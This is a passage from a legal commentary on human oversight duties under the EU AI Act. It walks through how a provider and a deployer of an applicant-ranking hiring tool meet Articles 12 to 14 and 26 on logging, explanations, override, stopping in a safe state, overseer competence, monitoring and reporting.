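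The same idea applies to a CV in a language or file format that the ranking tool handles badly. If the tool gives it a low score, such as 12, the recruiter can't distinguish it from an unsuitable person's application. Leaving it unscored in a separate queue shows the recruiter that the tool has not assessed it.

The provider also has to decide how readily the tool raises an alert. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the tool seriously misjudges 50 of them. At one setting, it flags 100 applications and catches 30 of the errors. At a more sensitive setting, it flags 400 and catches 45, but 355 of those 400 warnings are false, and the recruiter may start to dismiss them without checking. The EDPS calls this risk "alert fatigue" and argues that when an operator misses a warning, investigators should ask why the system allowed an unmanageable number of alerts.

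Even good alerts cover only problems the tool can recognise, so sampling decisions for human review is an additional safeguard. The EDPS describes sampling as a practical option where staff cannot review every decision, and recommends representative samples with closer checks on high-risk or low-confidence cases. The ranking tool could pick some low-ranked applications at random and prompt the recruiter to read them before the vacancy closes. Reviewing them by then matters because the EDPS's main objection to sampling is that it often finds errors only after the decision has taken effect. Sampling would still not protect applicants outside the sample.

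AESIA also proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to expose automation bias by testing whether people notice them. In the welfare example, the system proposes an amount that does not match a family's income, and the official has to mark it as wrong and give the correct range. AESIA wants providers to offer the mode only in test environments, because in live use it could cause a real error. The guide sets no pass mark for this test.

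The EDPS, by contrast, recommends planting false cases during real work. In X-ray screening, Threat Image Projection inserts fictional dangerous items at unpredictable intervals, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one. The two positions are compatible if the planted case cannot harm anyone. An invented applicant who is removed from the list before any interviews would be fairly safe, but a deliberately wrong score for a real applicant could lose that person a job.

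### Interpreting a score correctly

Article 14(4)(c) requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, so the provider of a system that ranks job applicants has to say what the score measures. A score of 82 might estimate how closely an applicant resembles people the chain has hired before, how likely a recruiter is to invite them, or how well they match the job description. A recruiter who mistakes resemblance to past staff for suitability may repeat old hiring habits without noticing.

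People reading a ranked list also tend to assume that a score of 82 is better than a score of 80. If the tool's margin of error is ten points, that difference means little. The firm could show broad bands, or a range around each score, instead of an exact order.

The EDPS recommends confidence scores, which help operators judge how reliable a particular output is. They are useful only if they are accurate, meaning that about 80 per cent of outputs with 80 per cent confidence should be right. This is hard to check in recruitment because the chain never learns how rejected applicants would have done the job. The firm could compare the tool's rankings with those of experienced recruiters who have not seen its scores. "Accuracy" would then mean agreement with recruiters, whose judgements may be biased, and the firm should explain this to its customers.

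Explanations also help people interpret the system's output. A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general, such as how much weight it gives to work experience, while a local explanation covers one case. AESIA recommends ordering information from the most general to the most particular and using counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. For example, the tool might show that an applicant would have ranked 35th instead of 140th with a forklift licence. If the job doesn't involve driving a forklift, the recruiter can tell that the ranking is faulty.

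The Act does not prescribe these techniques, and Article 13 requires the instructions to cover explanation features only "where applicable". The EDPS notes that many scholars recommend models that people can follow directly, such as decision trees, for high-stakes decisions. Techniques that explain a complex model after the fact are a partial substitute. A firm can lawfully choose a complex model, but then it has more work to do before a recruiter can interpret the results correctly.

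Explanations can also mislead. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case notes, some with machine-learning recommendations and explanations. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but simple explanation, they chose the right treatment significantly less often. Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose work the EDPS also cites, suggest that well-designed explanations can reduce over-reliance, and found that people value explanations most when the task is hard and the explanation is simple. Simple explanations seem to help when the system is right but hurt when it is wrong. These results do not transfer directly to recruiters, but they give the firm a reason to test its explanations on faulty rankings as well as good ones.

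Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could overrule it, but according to the EDPS, the way it presented its results made it hard to judge whether they were accurate or suited the individual. Heavy workloads, poor training and managers who discouraged changes also contributed to the problem, so a better interface alone might not have solved it.

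### What the logs have to record

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these logs are meant to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the product after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

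The Act sets a minimum list of data to record only for remote biometric identification, and that list includes the identity of the people who verified a match. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what to record for other systems, and that the provider has to derive this from the purposes of record-keeping. The firm could record the version of the tool, the vacancy, each score and each warning.

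AESIA recommends logging both the action that the system proposed and the action that the person took. This is probably the most useful record for judging oversight. If a hiring tool logs only its scores, the employer cannot tell from the log whether recruiters ever disagree with the tool. If it logs both actions, the employer might see that recruiters accepted 99 per cent of the proposed shortlists, but would still have to find out whether the shortlists were good or the recruiters had stopped checking. Article 12 does not expressly require a hiring tool to record the human decision, so a provider that omits it would not necessarily breach the Act.

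### What the firm writes down and hands over

The provider describes the oversight measures in two sets of documents. The instructions for use, under Article 13, go to the deployer. The technical documentation, under Article 11 and Annex IV, is for national authorities and notified bodies, which use it to assess whether the system complies.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to include at least the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, known circumstances that may create risks, the oversight measures, and the means of collecting, storing and interpreting logs. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", which is difficult for a complex product. *Recital 72*, on the Future of Life Institute's site, recommends including examples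 of the system's limitations and of uses to avoid, in terms that suit the deployer's likely knowledge.

The provider must prepare the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires it to include an assessment of the oversight measures needed, descriptions of the user interface and the risk management system, dated and signed test reports, and an explanation of why the performance metrics suit the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, small and medium-sized firms, and since the Omnibus somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may provide this information in a simplified form.

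The table shows what this could involve for the ranking tool. Most of the subjects in the last two columns come from Article 13 and Annex IV, but the features listed are only one way to meet Article 14. The tool would also need controls for overriding and stopping it.

| Subject | What the firm designs | What it documents for the authorities | What it gives the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | A warning when a vacancy is not for shop or warehouse work | Foreseeable misuses and the reasons for each measure | The jobs covered, with examples of uses to avoid |
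| Scores | Bands or ranges instead of exact ranks | The accuracy metrics, why they are suitable, and test results | What the score measures and how accurate it is, where appropriate by group |
| Unreadable applications | A separate queue with no score | Tests with different languages and file formats | A procedure for reading these applications in full |
| Explanations | The main factors behind a score and a counterfactual | An assessment of how recruiters interpret them | A guide to reading them, including known failures |
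| Monitoring | An overview of score patterns, and random samples of low-ranked applicants | The alert settings and how the firm chose them | What to do about each type of alert |
| Logs | Automatic records of scores, warnings and recruiters' decisions | The events recorded and the purpose of each | How to collect, store and interpret the records |

AESIA's own checklist is longer, with 32 documents divided between provider and deployer. AESIA asks the provider for eight separate interface manuals, one for each requirement that the deployer monitors. The Act does not require separate manuals, and a small firm would probably do better to combine them, since recruiters are unlikely to read eight.

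### When the chain becomes the provider

These duties pass to the customer if it becomes the provider under Article 25(1). The chain becomes the provider if it puts its own brand on the ranking tool, even if it changes nothing else. The European Commission's *Article 25* adds that this is "without prejudice" to a contract that allocates the obligations differently, so the chain and the firm can agree that the firm will keep performing them.

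A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Suppose the chain's IT department changes the software to score unreadable CVs zero instead of putting them in a separate queue. The recruiter can then no longer tell a technical failure from a weak applicant. This probably affects compliance with Article 14, which would make the chain the provider. Retraining the model on the chain's own hiring records could have the same effect. If the original provider had planned for such retraining, assessed it and described it in the instructions, it would not count as a substantial modification.

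The chain might also skip the specialist tool and use a general chatbot to rank applicants. If the chatbot was not previously high-risk, this would change the chatbot's purpose and make the chain the provider of a high-risk system. The chain would then need its own risk management, interface, logs and documentation for the system, though it may know little about how the chatbot works.

In this situation, Article 25(2) obliges the original provider to cooperate with the new one. Since July 2026, this cooperation has expressly included, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception could protect the maker of the chatbot, but not the firm behind the ranking tool, because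 the tool was high-risk from the start. The firm remains the provider of the copies it has sold to other employers.

Providers also depend on their own suppliers. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, notes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. If the ranking tool runs on another company's language model, the firm may not know why the model handles some CVs badly. Article 25(4) therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the firm needs to comply. This duty does not cover suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. If the firm uses an open-source program to extract text from CVs, it has no right under Article 25(4) to a list of the program's known faults and has to find them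 through its own tests.

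## Overriding an output and stopping the system

An overseer who notices a fault must also be able to act on it. Article 14(4) covers overriding an output, such as one applicant's score, in point (d) and stopping the running system in point (e). A recruiter who thinks the ranking tool has underrated a former warehouse supervisor needs to be able to override that score. If the recruiter finds that the tool has dropped the second page of every CV since Monday's update, they also need to be able to stop it.

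### One output or the whole system

Under point (d), the overseer may do four things "in any particular situation". The recruiter can fill a vacancy without the tool (not use it), read a score and give it no weight (disregard it), invite an applicant whom the tool recommended rejecting (override it), or withdraw a rejection that has already gone out (reverse it). The verb "reverse" suggests that the legislators expected some outputs to take effect before a person corrected them.

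AESIA reads point (d) as being about autonomy, in that people decide when to use the system and can override its decisions. In its view, point (e) goes further by requiring a mechanism or a procedure for deactivating the system, or both.

Point (e) covers two abilities. Intervening changes how the system operates while it keeps running, for example by taking one vacancy out of the tool or blocking its automatic emails. Interrupting halts the system. Because "or" joins the two, a provider might argue that it need offer only one. The better reading is probably that the overseer can choose between them, because recital 73 refers to a person who can decide "if, when and how to intervene" or stop the system. A provider that offered no way to halt its product would have to rely on the words "as appropriate and proportionate".

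Approving outputs one by one does not give anyone the ability described in point (e). *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper that classifies the ways people take part in running AI systems, defines human oversight as supervising, monitoring and intervening in a running process. On this account, a person who merely rubber-stamps outputs provides no meaningful oversight, and a well-designed way to watch the process and step in may protect people better. AESIA prefers validating each action beforehand because some effects on fundamental rights are difficult to reverse. The choice between these arrangements depends partly on whether anyone can undo the system's effects. Prior validation matters more for an insulin dose, which a doctor cannot take back, than for a low score that a recruiter can correct before anyone acts on it.

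### What makes an override real

Bauer (2026), the head of a compliance consultancy, writes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on contract penalties, that Article 14 requires that a person be able to override an output, not that a person be present. He adds that outsiders can observe only the procedure, such as who received training, which is a poor proxy for this ability. The presence of a button marked "change score" is an equally poor proxy for it.

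An overseer has to see an output to override it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes a process in which software extracts information from CVs, converts it into a comparable form, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist. Recruiters review only the shortlist, so they never see the applicants the software left off. The firm therefore has to give them access to the full list, with the original applications.

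The overseer also needs time to intervene before the output takes effect. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law governs halting dangerous technologies, Perez (2026) gives the example of a financial agent that sells investments faster than its owner can read the confirmations. The owner has the right to overrule the agent but no time to do so. A hiring tool that sends rejections as soon as it finishes scoring creates the same problem, which the firm could solve by holding the emails for three working days.

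People cannot wait for, or check, every step of a long task, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a paper on controlling software agents that operate other programs, sorts actions by their consequences. Low-risk reading of data goes ahead with logging, while external messages, payments and deletions need fresh approval. This reserves people's attention for the actions that are hardest to undo. Under the paper's reading of Article 14, the person must be able to withdraw permission during the task, so a consent screen at the start is not enough.

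Authority comes mainly from the deployer, but the provider's design can undermine it. If accepting a ranking takes one click and changing it takes a written justification and a manager's approval, recruiters have a strong incentive to accept. The firm could ask for a short reason for every decision, or for a random sample of decisions, so that disagreeing takes no more effort than agreeing.

The freedom not to use the system has little practical effect if nobody can do the work without it. Reading 600 applications at five minutes each takes 50 hours, and a chain that has cut its recruitment team since buying the tool may not have enough staff. AESIA expects an organisation to have both the option of immediate deactivation and a business continuity plan for restoring the process that the system supported. The firm cannot supply recruiters, but it can make manual review practical by letting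 the chain export the original applications and sort them without scores.

Reversing an output depends on what the tool records. If it overwrites "under review" with "rejected" and stores no history, a recruiter cannot restore the earlier status or see what followed from the score. Some effects are irreversible whatever the tool records. Once an employer has hired someone, for example, it cannot give that job to an overlooked applicant without harming the person it hired. Where irreversible effects are likely, the employer has to let staff override the output before it takes effect, through a waiting period or an approval step.

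An overseer who is able to override or stop a system may still not do so. Perez cites an aviation study in which pilots abandoned only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required them to and they had the means to do so. In a discussion of the draft Act, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that automation bias may also interfere with an AI overseer's intentions. A recruiter who trusts an AI tool too much, for example, may not want to overrule it.

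### What "safe state" means

The Act requires a halt in a safe state but, as Perez points out, does not define "safe state" or explain how a system reaches one. The idea is familiar from functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with control systems whose failure could cause harm. Engineers define each process's safe state in advance and design the shutdown to reach it. In a chemical plant, for example, sensors, control logic and valves bring the process to that state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Designers often arrange the equipment so that a loss of power has the same effect.

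Switching everything off is sometimes the wrong way to reach a safe state. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes a stop that cuts the power immediately from a controlled stop that cuts it only after the machine has stopped. Cutting the power to a reactor without regard to its pressure, temperature and contents could cause the explosion or toxic release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent, so operators have to shut it down in a set order.

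The safe state also has to last after the system has stopped. In July 2013, a crew parked a freight train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec without setting enough hand brakes to hold it on their own. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down as the railway's instructions directed. Everyone involved had reason to think the train was safe, but the locomotive had been supplying the air brakes, which slowly lost pressure once it was off. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

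Functional safety deals mainly with physical harm, whereas Article 14(2) also covers fundamental rights. A workable reading is that a halted AI system is in a safe state when it no longer creates risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and its absence does not create serious new ones. Each provider would have to work out how this applies to its own product.

### A waterworks and a hiring tool

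Suppose an AI system that adjusts the chlorine dose at a waterworks as the water's flow and quality change is classed as a high-risk safety component. If the stop button cut power to the dosing pump, unchlorinated water would enter the network. If it froze the pump at its last setting, the dose would be wrong as soon as the flow changed. Closing the outlet would protect people from unsafe water, but homes and hospitals would have no water once the reservoirs emptied.

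A safer stop would alert the operator and transfer control to a simple conventional device that doses in proportion to the flow. The AI system would halt while the water kept running. This is consistent with point (e), which requires the AI system to halt but not the process it controls.

The same distinction helps in applying AESIA's advice that every system, whatever its level of autonomy, should have a mechanism for immediate deactivation. In its example of an insulin pump, switching off the pump could endanger a patient who depends on it, but switching off the software that proposes doses and returning to a doctor-approved schedule could happen immediately and with much less danger.

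Stopping the hiring tool is easy. Suppose it scores the day's applications every night, and a recruiter discovers on Friday that it has been skipping the second page of every CV since Monday. Nobody is hurt if it scores nothing on Friday night, but it has already scored 400 applications with the fault. The chain has rejected 250 of the applicants, invited 30 to interviews and not yet decided on the other 120.

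The 120 undecided cases are simple to correct, since the firm can delete the scores and run the corrected tool, or recruiters can read the applications. For the 250 rejections, the chain has to find the people affected, reassess them and write to those it should have considered. Some of the 30 interview places may have gone to the wrong people, and if the chain has already filled a post, it may have no good remedy. Stopping the system reverses none of these effects. Perez notes that an agent's messages, payments and changes to records also remain after a halt, and that actions already under way may continue.

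The safe state for the hiring tool therefore has to cover its pending actions. If 60 rejection emails are waiting in a queue when the recruiter presses "stop", the tool should hold them. Otherwise, it would keep rejecting candidates after the recruiter had stopped it.

Point (e) does not mention undoing past decisions. The word "reverse" appears only in point (d), which deals with particular situations, so the chain would have to reverse the 250 rejections case by case. That is realistic only if the tool can list every output from a given software version or period, with the decision that followed each one. Article 14 does not expressly require this function, but without it a provider would find it hard to argue that people can effectively oversee a tool that works in batches.

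### What a "similar procedure" can be

The words "or a similar procedure" mean the provider does not have to install a physical button. The most specific criteria in the guidance come from *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications that predates the final Act. For applications with high safety requirements, the catalogue requires a stop function that takes priority over all other functions, ends the threats from the parts it controls, and stays active until someone explicitly confirms a reset. These criteria draw on ISO 10218-1, a safety standard for industrial robots, but they apply equally well to a menu command. If only certain people may use the function, the developer has to justify the restriction in terms of risk.

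AESIA accepts a procedure in place of a technical mechanism, so a written sequence of steps could qualify in its view. AESIA expects the provider's manuals to describe how the deployer can interrupt the system.

Software that runs across several companies' computers may need to be stopped in a particular order. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, its connections to other tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Halting it at any one of them can leave something unfinished elsewhere. If the hiring tool sends each CV to another company's language model, cutting that connection stops the model's answers but not the tool. A badly designed tool might record each missing answer as a score of zero and reject the applicant. A better procedure would be to stop accepting applications first, then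 hold the outgoing emails, and disconnect the model last.

The overseer must also be able to trigger the procedure, because Article 14(4) gives these abilities to the people who carry out oversight. If a recruiter can only email the firm's support desk on Friday and wait until Monday for an answer, the firm, not the recruiter, can stop the tool. A call to the chain's own IT department might be enough for a hiring tool, provided someone answers and the emails are held in the meantime. A call would be too slow for the waterworks, where the operator needs a control on the spot.

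Article 14 does not specify who should order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. Perez regards these as the main gaps in the Act's approach to stopping, although deployers have a separate duty to suspend use in certain cases. Aviation has firmer rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and lifted the ban in November 2020 only once it had specified the corrective work each aircraft needed before flying. A provider could do something similar on a smaller scale by listing in its instructions for use the signs that justify a halt, the staff who may order one and the checks required before a restart.

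### When intervention makes things worse

Human intervention can cause harm. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* says that a sudden shutdown may leave a threat in place because the application is no longer acting on it, and that developers should document that they have instructed users about this risk. Parliament's rejected exception would have addressed the problem by allowing some systems to have no stop function.

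The adopted text of Article 14 requires the system to halt in a safe state, so a provider whose product would be dangerous to stop abruptly has to build a slower or more careful procedure. If no safe way of halting exists, the provider might rely on the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" to leave the function out. It would then have to explain to the authorities how people can effectively oversee a system that nobody can safely stop, and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

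Modern trains use such a procedure. A passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. Perez describes a 2013 incident at Holland Park station in London, when smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. An AI system that needs several minutes to reach a safe state should therefore confirm at once that it has received the command and show what it is doing, because a worried operator may otherwise cut the power.

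Another objection is that, as Perez notes, people sometimes overrule a machine when it is right, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Suppose the hiring tool misjudges 10 of 100 applicants. A recruiter who corrects six of these errors but also overturns nine sound judgements leaves 13 errors, three more than the tool made alone. Overrides improve accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

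Point (d) does not oblige anyone to overrule the system, and Article 14(2) aims to reduce risks, which is different from reducing the number of errors. If all nine of the recruiter's mistakes were unnecessary invitations, the overrides could still be worthwhile, because the chain would lose a few hours on interviews while the six corrections might include people the tool had wrongly excluded from a job. If the nine mistakes were wrongful rejections, the recruiter would have made things worse, and nothing in point (d) would have prevented it. The provider can reduce this danger by showing recruiters how their past overrides turned out, where the chain has that information.

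Some engineers let the machine limit the person. Certain aircraft control systems can take over from the crew to keep the plane within safe limits, and Perez argues that the safest design is sometimes for a machine to stop itself before calling a person. The AI Act leaves room for automatic stops. Recital 75 mentions mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its own operation when it detects certain anomalies, and these can exist alongside the overseer's own power to stop the system.

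A system that blocked a person's override would be harder to reconcile with point (d), which applies "in any particular situation". The provider could try to justify the block as proportionate, but it may be able to avoid the conflict by placing the limit outside the AI system. At the waterworks, an independent safety device could cap the chlorine dose, whether the operator or the AI system had set it. The operator could then overrule the AI system at any time but could not add a dangerous amount of chlorine to the water.

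## What deployers must do under Article 26

The supermarket chain that buys the ranking tool has its own duties, whatever the software firm has built into the product. *Article 26*, published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets them out in twelve paragraphs. The Omnibus amended Articles 25 and 27 but not Article 26. The duties in Article 26 begin on the same dates as those in Article 14.

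The exemption for older systems seems to cover deployers too, because Article 111(2) refers to "operators" of high-risk systems, a term that includes deployers under the Act. So a chain using an exempt tool might have no duties under Article 26. Recital 39 of the Omnibus explains the exemption mainly by the time providers need, so a court could doubt that the legislators meant to release deployers from appointing a competent overseer. But the wording of Article 111(2) favours the deployer.

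### Following the instructions

Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. Suppose the firm's instructions limit the tool to shop and warehouse jobs and require a recruiter to read in full every CV that the tool cannot read. The chain could block other kinds of vacancy in the software, give recruiters a written rule to read those CVs in full, and check that they follow it. Just sending the instructions to every store would probably not be enough.

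The quality of the instructions therefore matters to both sides. If the firm writes only "review the results carefully", the chain has little to follow and an authority has little to enforce.

Deployers must also ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose (Article 26(4)). The chain controls its job advertisements and application form. If the form has no field for warehouse experience gained abroad, the tool will underrate some applicants, and a recruiter who looks only at the scores may never learn why.

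### Competence, training, authority and support

Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not define any of these four terms.

Competence is the ability to judge the output. The recruiter has to know what shop and warehouse jobs involve and what a score of 82 means. An IT technician may understand the software but fail to recognise a good forklift driver's application. An experienced recruiter who reads 82 as an 82 per cent chance of success can't oversee the tool properly either.

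Training has to prepare the overseer for the particular system. A general online course on AI will not show a recruiter how this tool handles a scanned CV. According to CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, a law firm's commentary on the general training duty before the Omnibus, organisations using high-risk systems need context-specific training, and manuals or automated prompts are unlikely to be enough. The same reasoning applies to Article 26(2), which is more specific. The chain could have recruiters practise on old vacancies with known errors and repeat the exercise when the provider releases a new version.

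Authority means that the overseer's decision counts. A reviewer has no authority if they must follow the score, or must refer each disagreement to a manager who always sides with the tool. Targets can have the same effect as a ban on overruling the tool. If the chain expects 95 per cent of interviews to go to the tool's top-ranked applicants, or asks recruiters for reasons only when they overrule it, recruiters will soon stop overruling it. Managers in Poland's employment service discouraged changes to an algorithm's results in a similar way. Authority must also include stopping the tool. The recruiter who discovers on Friday that the tool is skipping pages needs permission to halt it, or a colleague on call who has that permission.

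The "necessary support" in Article 26(2) is what the overseer needs from the rest of the organisation. The article does not mention time, but a person without enough of it can hardly have that support. If one recruiter has a working day of seven and a half hours for a vacancy with 600 applications, that leaves 45 seconds for each. At five minutes per application, the recruiter could read only 90, so one person cannot genuinely review all 600 in a day. The chain could add staff, extend the deadline or decide which applications need a full reading.

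Reviewers under pressure may also use AI to do their work. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. McClune links this to the volume of work but gives no evidence for it, and the contractors were helping to train a model, not overseeing a high-risk system. The episode still suggests that deployers should check how their reviewers reach decisions.

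Article 26(2) refers to "persons" in the plural, so the chain can divide the task. Recruiters might review individual applications while an analyst at head office watches for patterns across vacancies. Each would need all four attributes for their own part. The arrangement fails if the analyst sees a fault but only the recruiters may stop the tool, and nobody has told them about the fault.

### How much freedom the deployer keeps

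Under Article 26(3), the duties to follow the instructions and assign overseers are "without prejudice" to the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities. The chain can therefore have one office do all the reviewing or leave it to each store. It can also use contractors, because Article 26(2) requires overseers to be natural persons with certain attributes but does not require them to be employees. McClune describes companies that dismissed senior staff and then rehired them as contractors to supervise the software that had replaced them, but gives no figures on how common this is.

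A staffing decision that makes oversight unworkable is the difficult case. A deployer could argue that "without prejudice" protects its staffing from review, so that an authority may ask whether it appointed a trained person but not how many hours that person has. But the freedom exists "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which weakens the argument. If the instructions call for someone to read in full every CV the system cannot read, and the chain gives nobody the time, it is not implementing the measure. An authority could probably find a breach without telling the chain how many recruiters to hire.

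The authority would have a weaker case if the instructions did not indicate any such measure, since it could rely only on the word "support". A firm that states in its instructions how long a proper review takes therefore gives its customers' overseers some protection.

Under Article 26(3), deployers must still meet their other obligations under EU and national law, including data protection and employment law.

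### Monitoring, reporting and suspending use

Under Article 26(5), deployers must monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions for use, and their next obligations depend on what they find.

| What the deployer finds | Whom it must inform | How quickly | Must it suspend use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information relevant to the provider's monitoring of its product after sale | The provider | No time given | No |
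| Reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed | The provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | Without undue delay | Yes |
| A serious incident | First the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately | Not stated separately |

"Risk" is narrower here than in everyday speech. The Act takes the term from EU product law, where it means potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for a product's purpose and foreseeable use. A deployer would not normally have to suspend a tool that misjudges a few applicants at about the error rate stated in its instructions, but would probably have to suspend one that skips the second page of every CV. The deployer does not need proof of a risk, because "reason to consider" that there is one is enough.

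A serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Older applicants tend to have longer CVs, so if the missing pages mainly cause older people to miss out on interviews, the result could be indirect age discrimination, and the chain might have to report it as a serious incident. If the chain cannot reach the firm, the provider's reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the chain with the necessary changes.

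The duty to suspend use under Article 26(5) covers only risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions. If a store manager uses the tool for supervisor posts, which the firm never tested it for, Article 26(1) requires the chain to end that use, but Article 26(5), read literally, does not require it to suspend the tool. Article 26(5) also does not specify when a suspended system may return to use.

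Checking for discrimination may require sensitive data. For example, the chain can't tell whether the tool gives disabled applicants lower scores unless it knows which applicants are disabled. Since the Omnibus, Article 4a has allowed, but not required, deployers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The Commission had proposed a less strict test, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary.

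### Keeping the logs

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless EU or national law provides otherwise. If the firm runs the ranking tool on its own servers, the chain may control none of the logs and would need a contractual right of access.

Six months could be too short a time to keep a hiring tool's logs if a rejected applicant can still bring a discrimination claim after that. But data protection law limits how long an employer may keep applicants' data. The employer has to weigh both when choosing a period and should record its reasons.

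The tool may log only its own scores, so a chain that wants to show later that its recruiters disagreed with those scores may have to record the recruiters' decisions itself.

### The rule for financial institutions

Banks, insurers and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfil the monitoring obligation in Article 26(5) by complying with those rules. They keep the AI system's logs with the documentation that financial services law requires. A bank that uses AI to rate borrowers therefore does not need a separate monitoring procedure for the AI Act.

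The rule mentions only "the monitoring obligation", so on the more natural reading the bank must still meet the other duties in Article 26(5), which are to report risks and serious incidents and to suspend a risky system. Article 26(2) has no special rule for financial institutions, so the bank must assign overseers with all four attributes like any other deployer. One weakness is that an institution's governance procedures may concentrate on its own financial risks and may not lead anyone to ask whether the system wrongly refused people credit.

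### Informing workers, applicants and authorities

Before using a high-risk system in the workplace, employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers. If the chain also uses such a system to rank its own staff for promotion, it has to tell them in advance. Under Article 26(11), deployers must also inform people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them, which covers the chain's outside applicants.

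These notices can help the overseer, because an applicant who knows that software scored the application has a reason to point out an error. But Article 26 does not entitle the applicant to reconsideration or require the notice to identify who oversees the system.

Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems. If they find that a system is missing from the EU database, they must not use it and must inform the provider or distributor. Police forces need authorisation for certain biometric searches under Article 26(10). All deployers must cooperate with the competent authorities.

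### Oversight in the fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using an Annex III system, under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to set prices and assess risks in life and health insurance. It does not cover critical infrastructure. The supermarket chain would not have to do this assessment for its hiring tool, but a public hospital that bought the same tool would.

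The fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 must cover human oversight. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists the required contents, which include the risks to the people affected, how the deployer implements the oversight measures according to the instructions for use, and the steps it will take if the risks materialise, including complaint mechanisms.

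The hospital could meet the description requirement by writing that a recruiter reviews each shortlist, and it would not have to show that these reviews catch errors. Still, putting the risks and the oversight measures in the same document may reveal that the measures do not address the risks. For example, if the hospital lists the risk that the tool underrates people with career breaks, reviewing the shortlist will not help, because those applicants are unlikely to be on it.

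The duty applies to the first use of the system. In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or one the provider has made. A provider's assessment will be of limited help with oversight, since the provider does not know who the reviewers will be or how much time they will have.

The Omnibus reduced the paperwork. If a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR already covers some of what Article 27 requires, the deployer can refer to it or copy the relevant parts. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, must provide a questionnaire template that allows for this. Article 26(9) requires deployers to use the provider's instructions when they carry out a data protection impact assessment. For a company outside Article 27, such as the chain, that assessment may be the main document that describes what its overseers do.

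### The softer AI literacy duty

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers the AI literacy of people who work with AI systems of any risk class. Until July 2026, it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf.

The European Commission had proposed to replace companies' AI literacy duty with a task for itself and the member states to foster AI literacy. The legislators kept the duty on companies but weakened it. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of" AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. In recital 8 of the Omnibus, the legislators explained that a stringent duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular.

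*The Digital Omnibus for AI is here*, a commentary by the Dutch consultancy ICTRecht, describes the change to the AI literacy duty as a shift from an obligation of result to an obligation of means. That contrast is a little too sharp, because the old version also asked only for a company's best efforts. ICTRecht expects little change at organisations that already took literacy seriously, but considerably more difficulty for regulators. The think tank interface argued in 2026 that the change would reduce companies' legal exposure without making the term "AI literacy" less vague.

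The Omnibus did not amend Article 26, so its training duty for overseers still applies. The sentence about not guaranteeing a level of literacy begins with "This obligation", meaning the one in Article 4. Article 26(2) requires overseers who "have" the necessary competence and training, so a deployer that offered a course but appointed someone who had learned nothing from it would not comply. Lewis Silkin reads the two provisions in the same way. The Commission treated them as separate before the Omnibus, in FAQs that Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) summarises.

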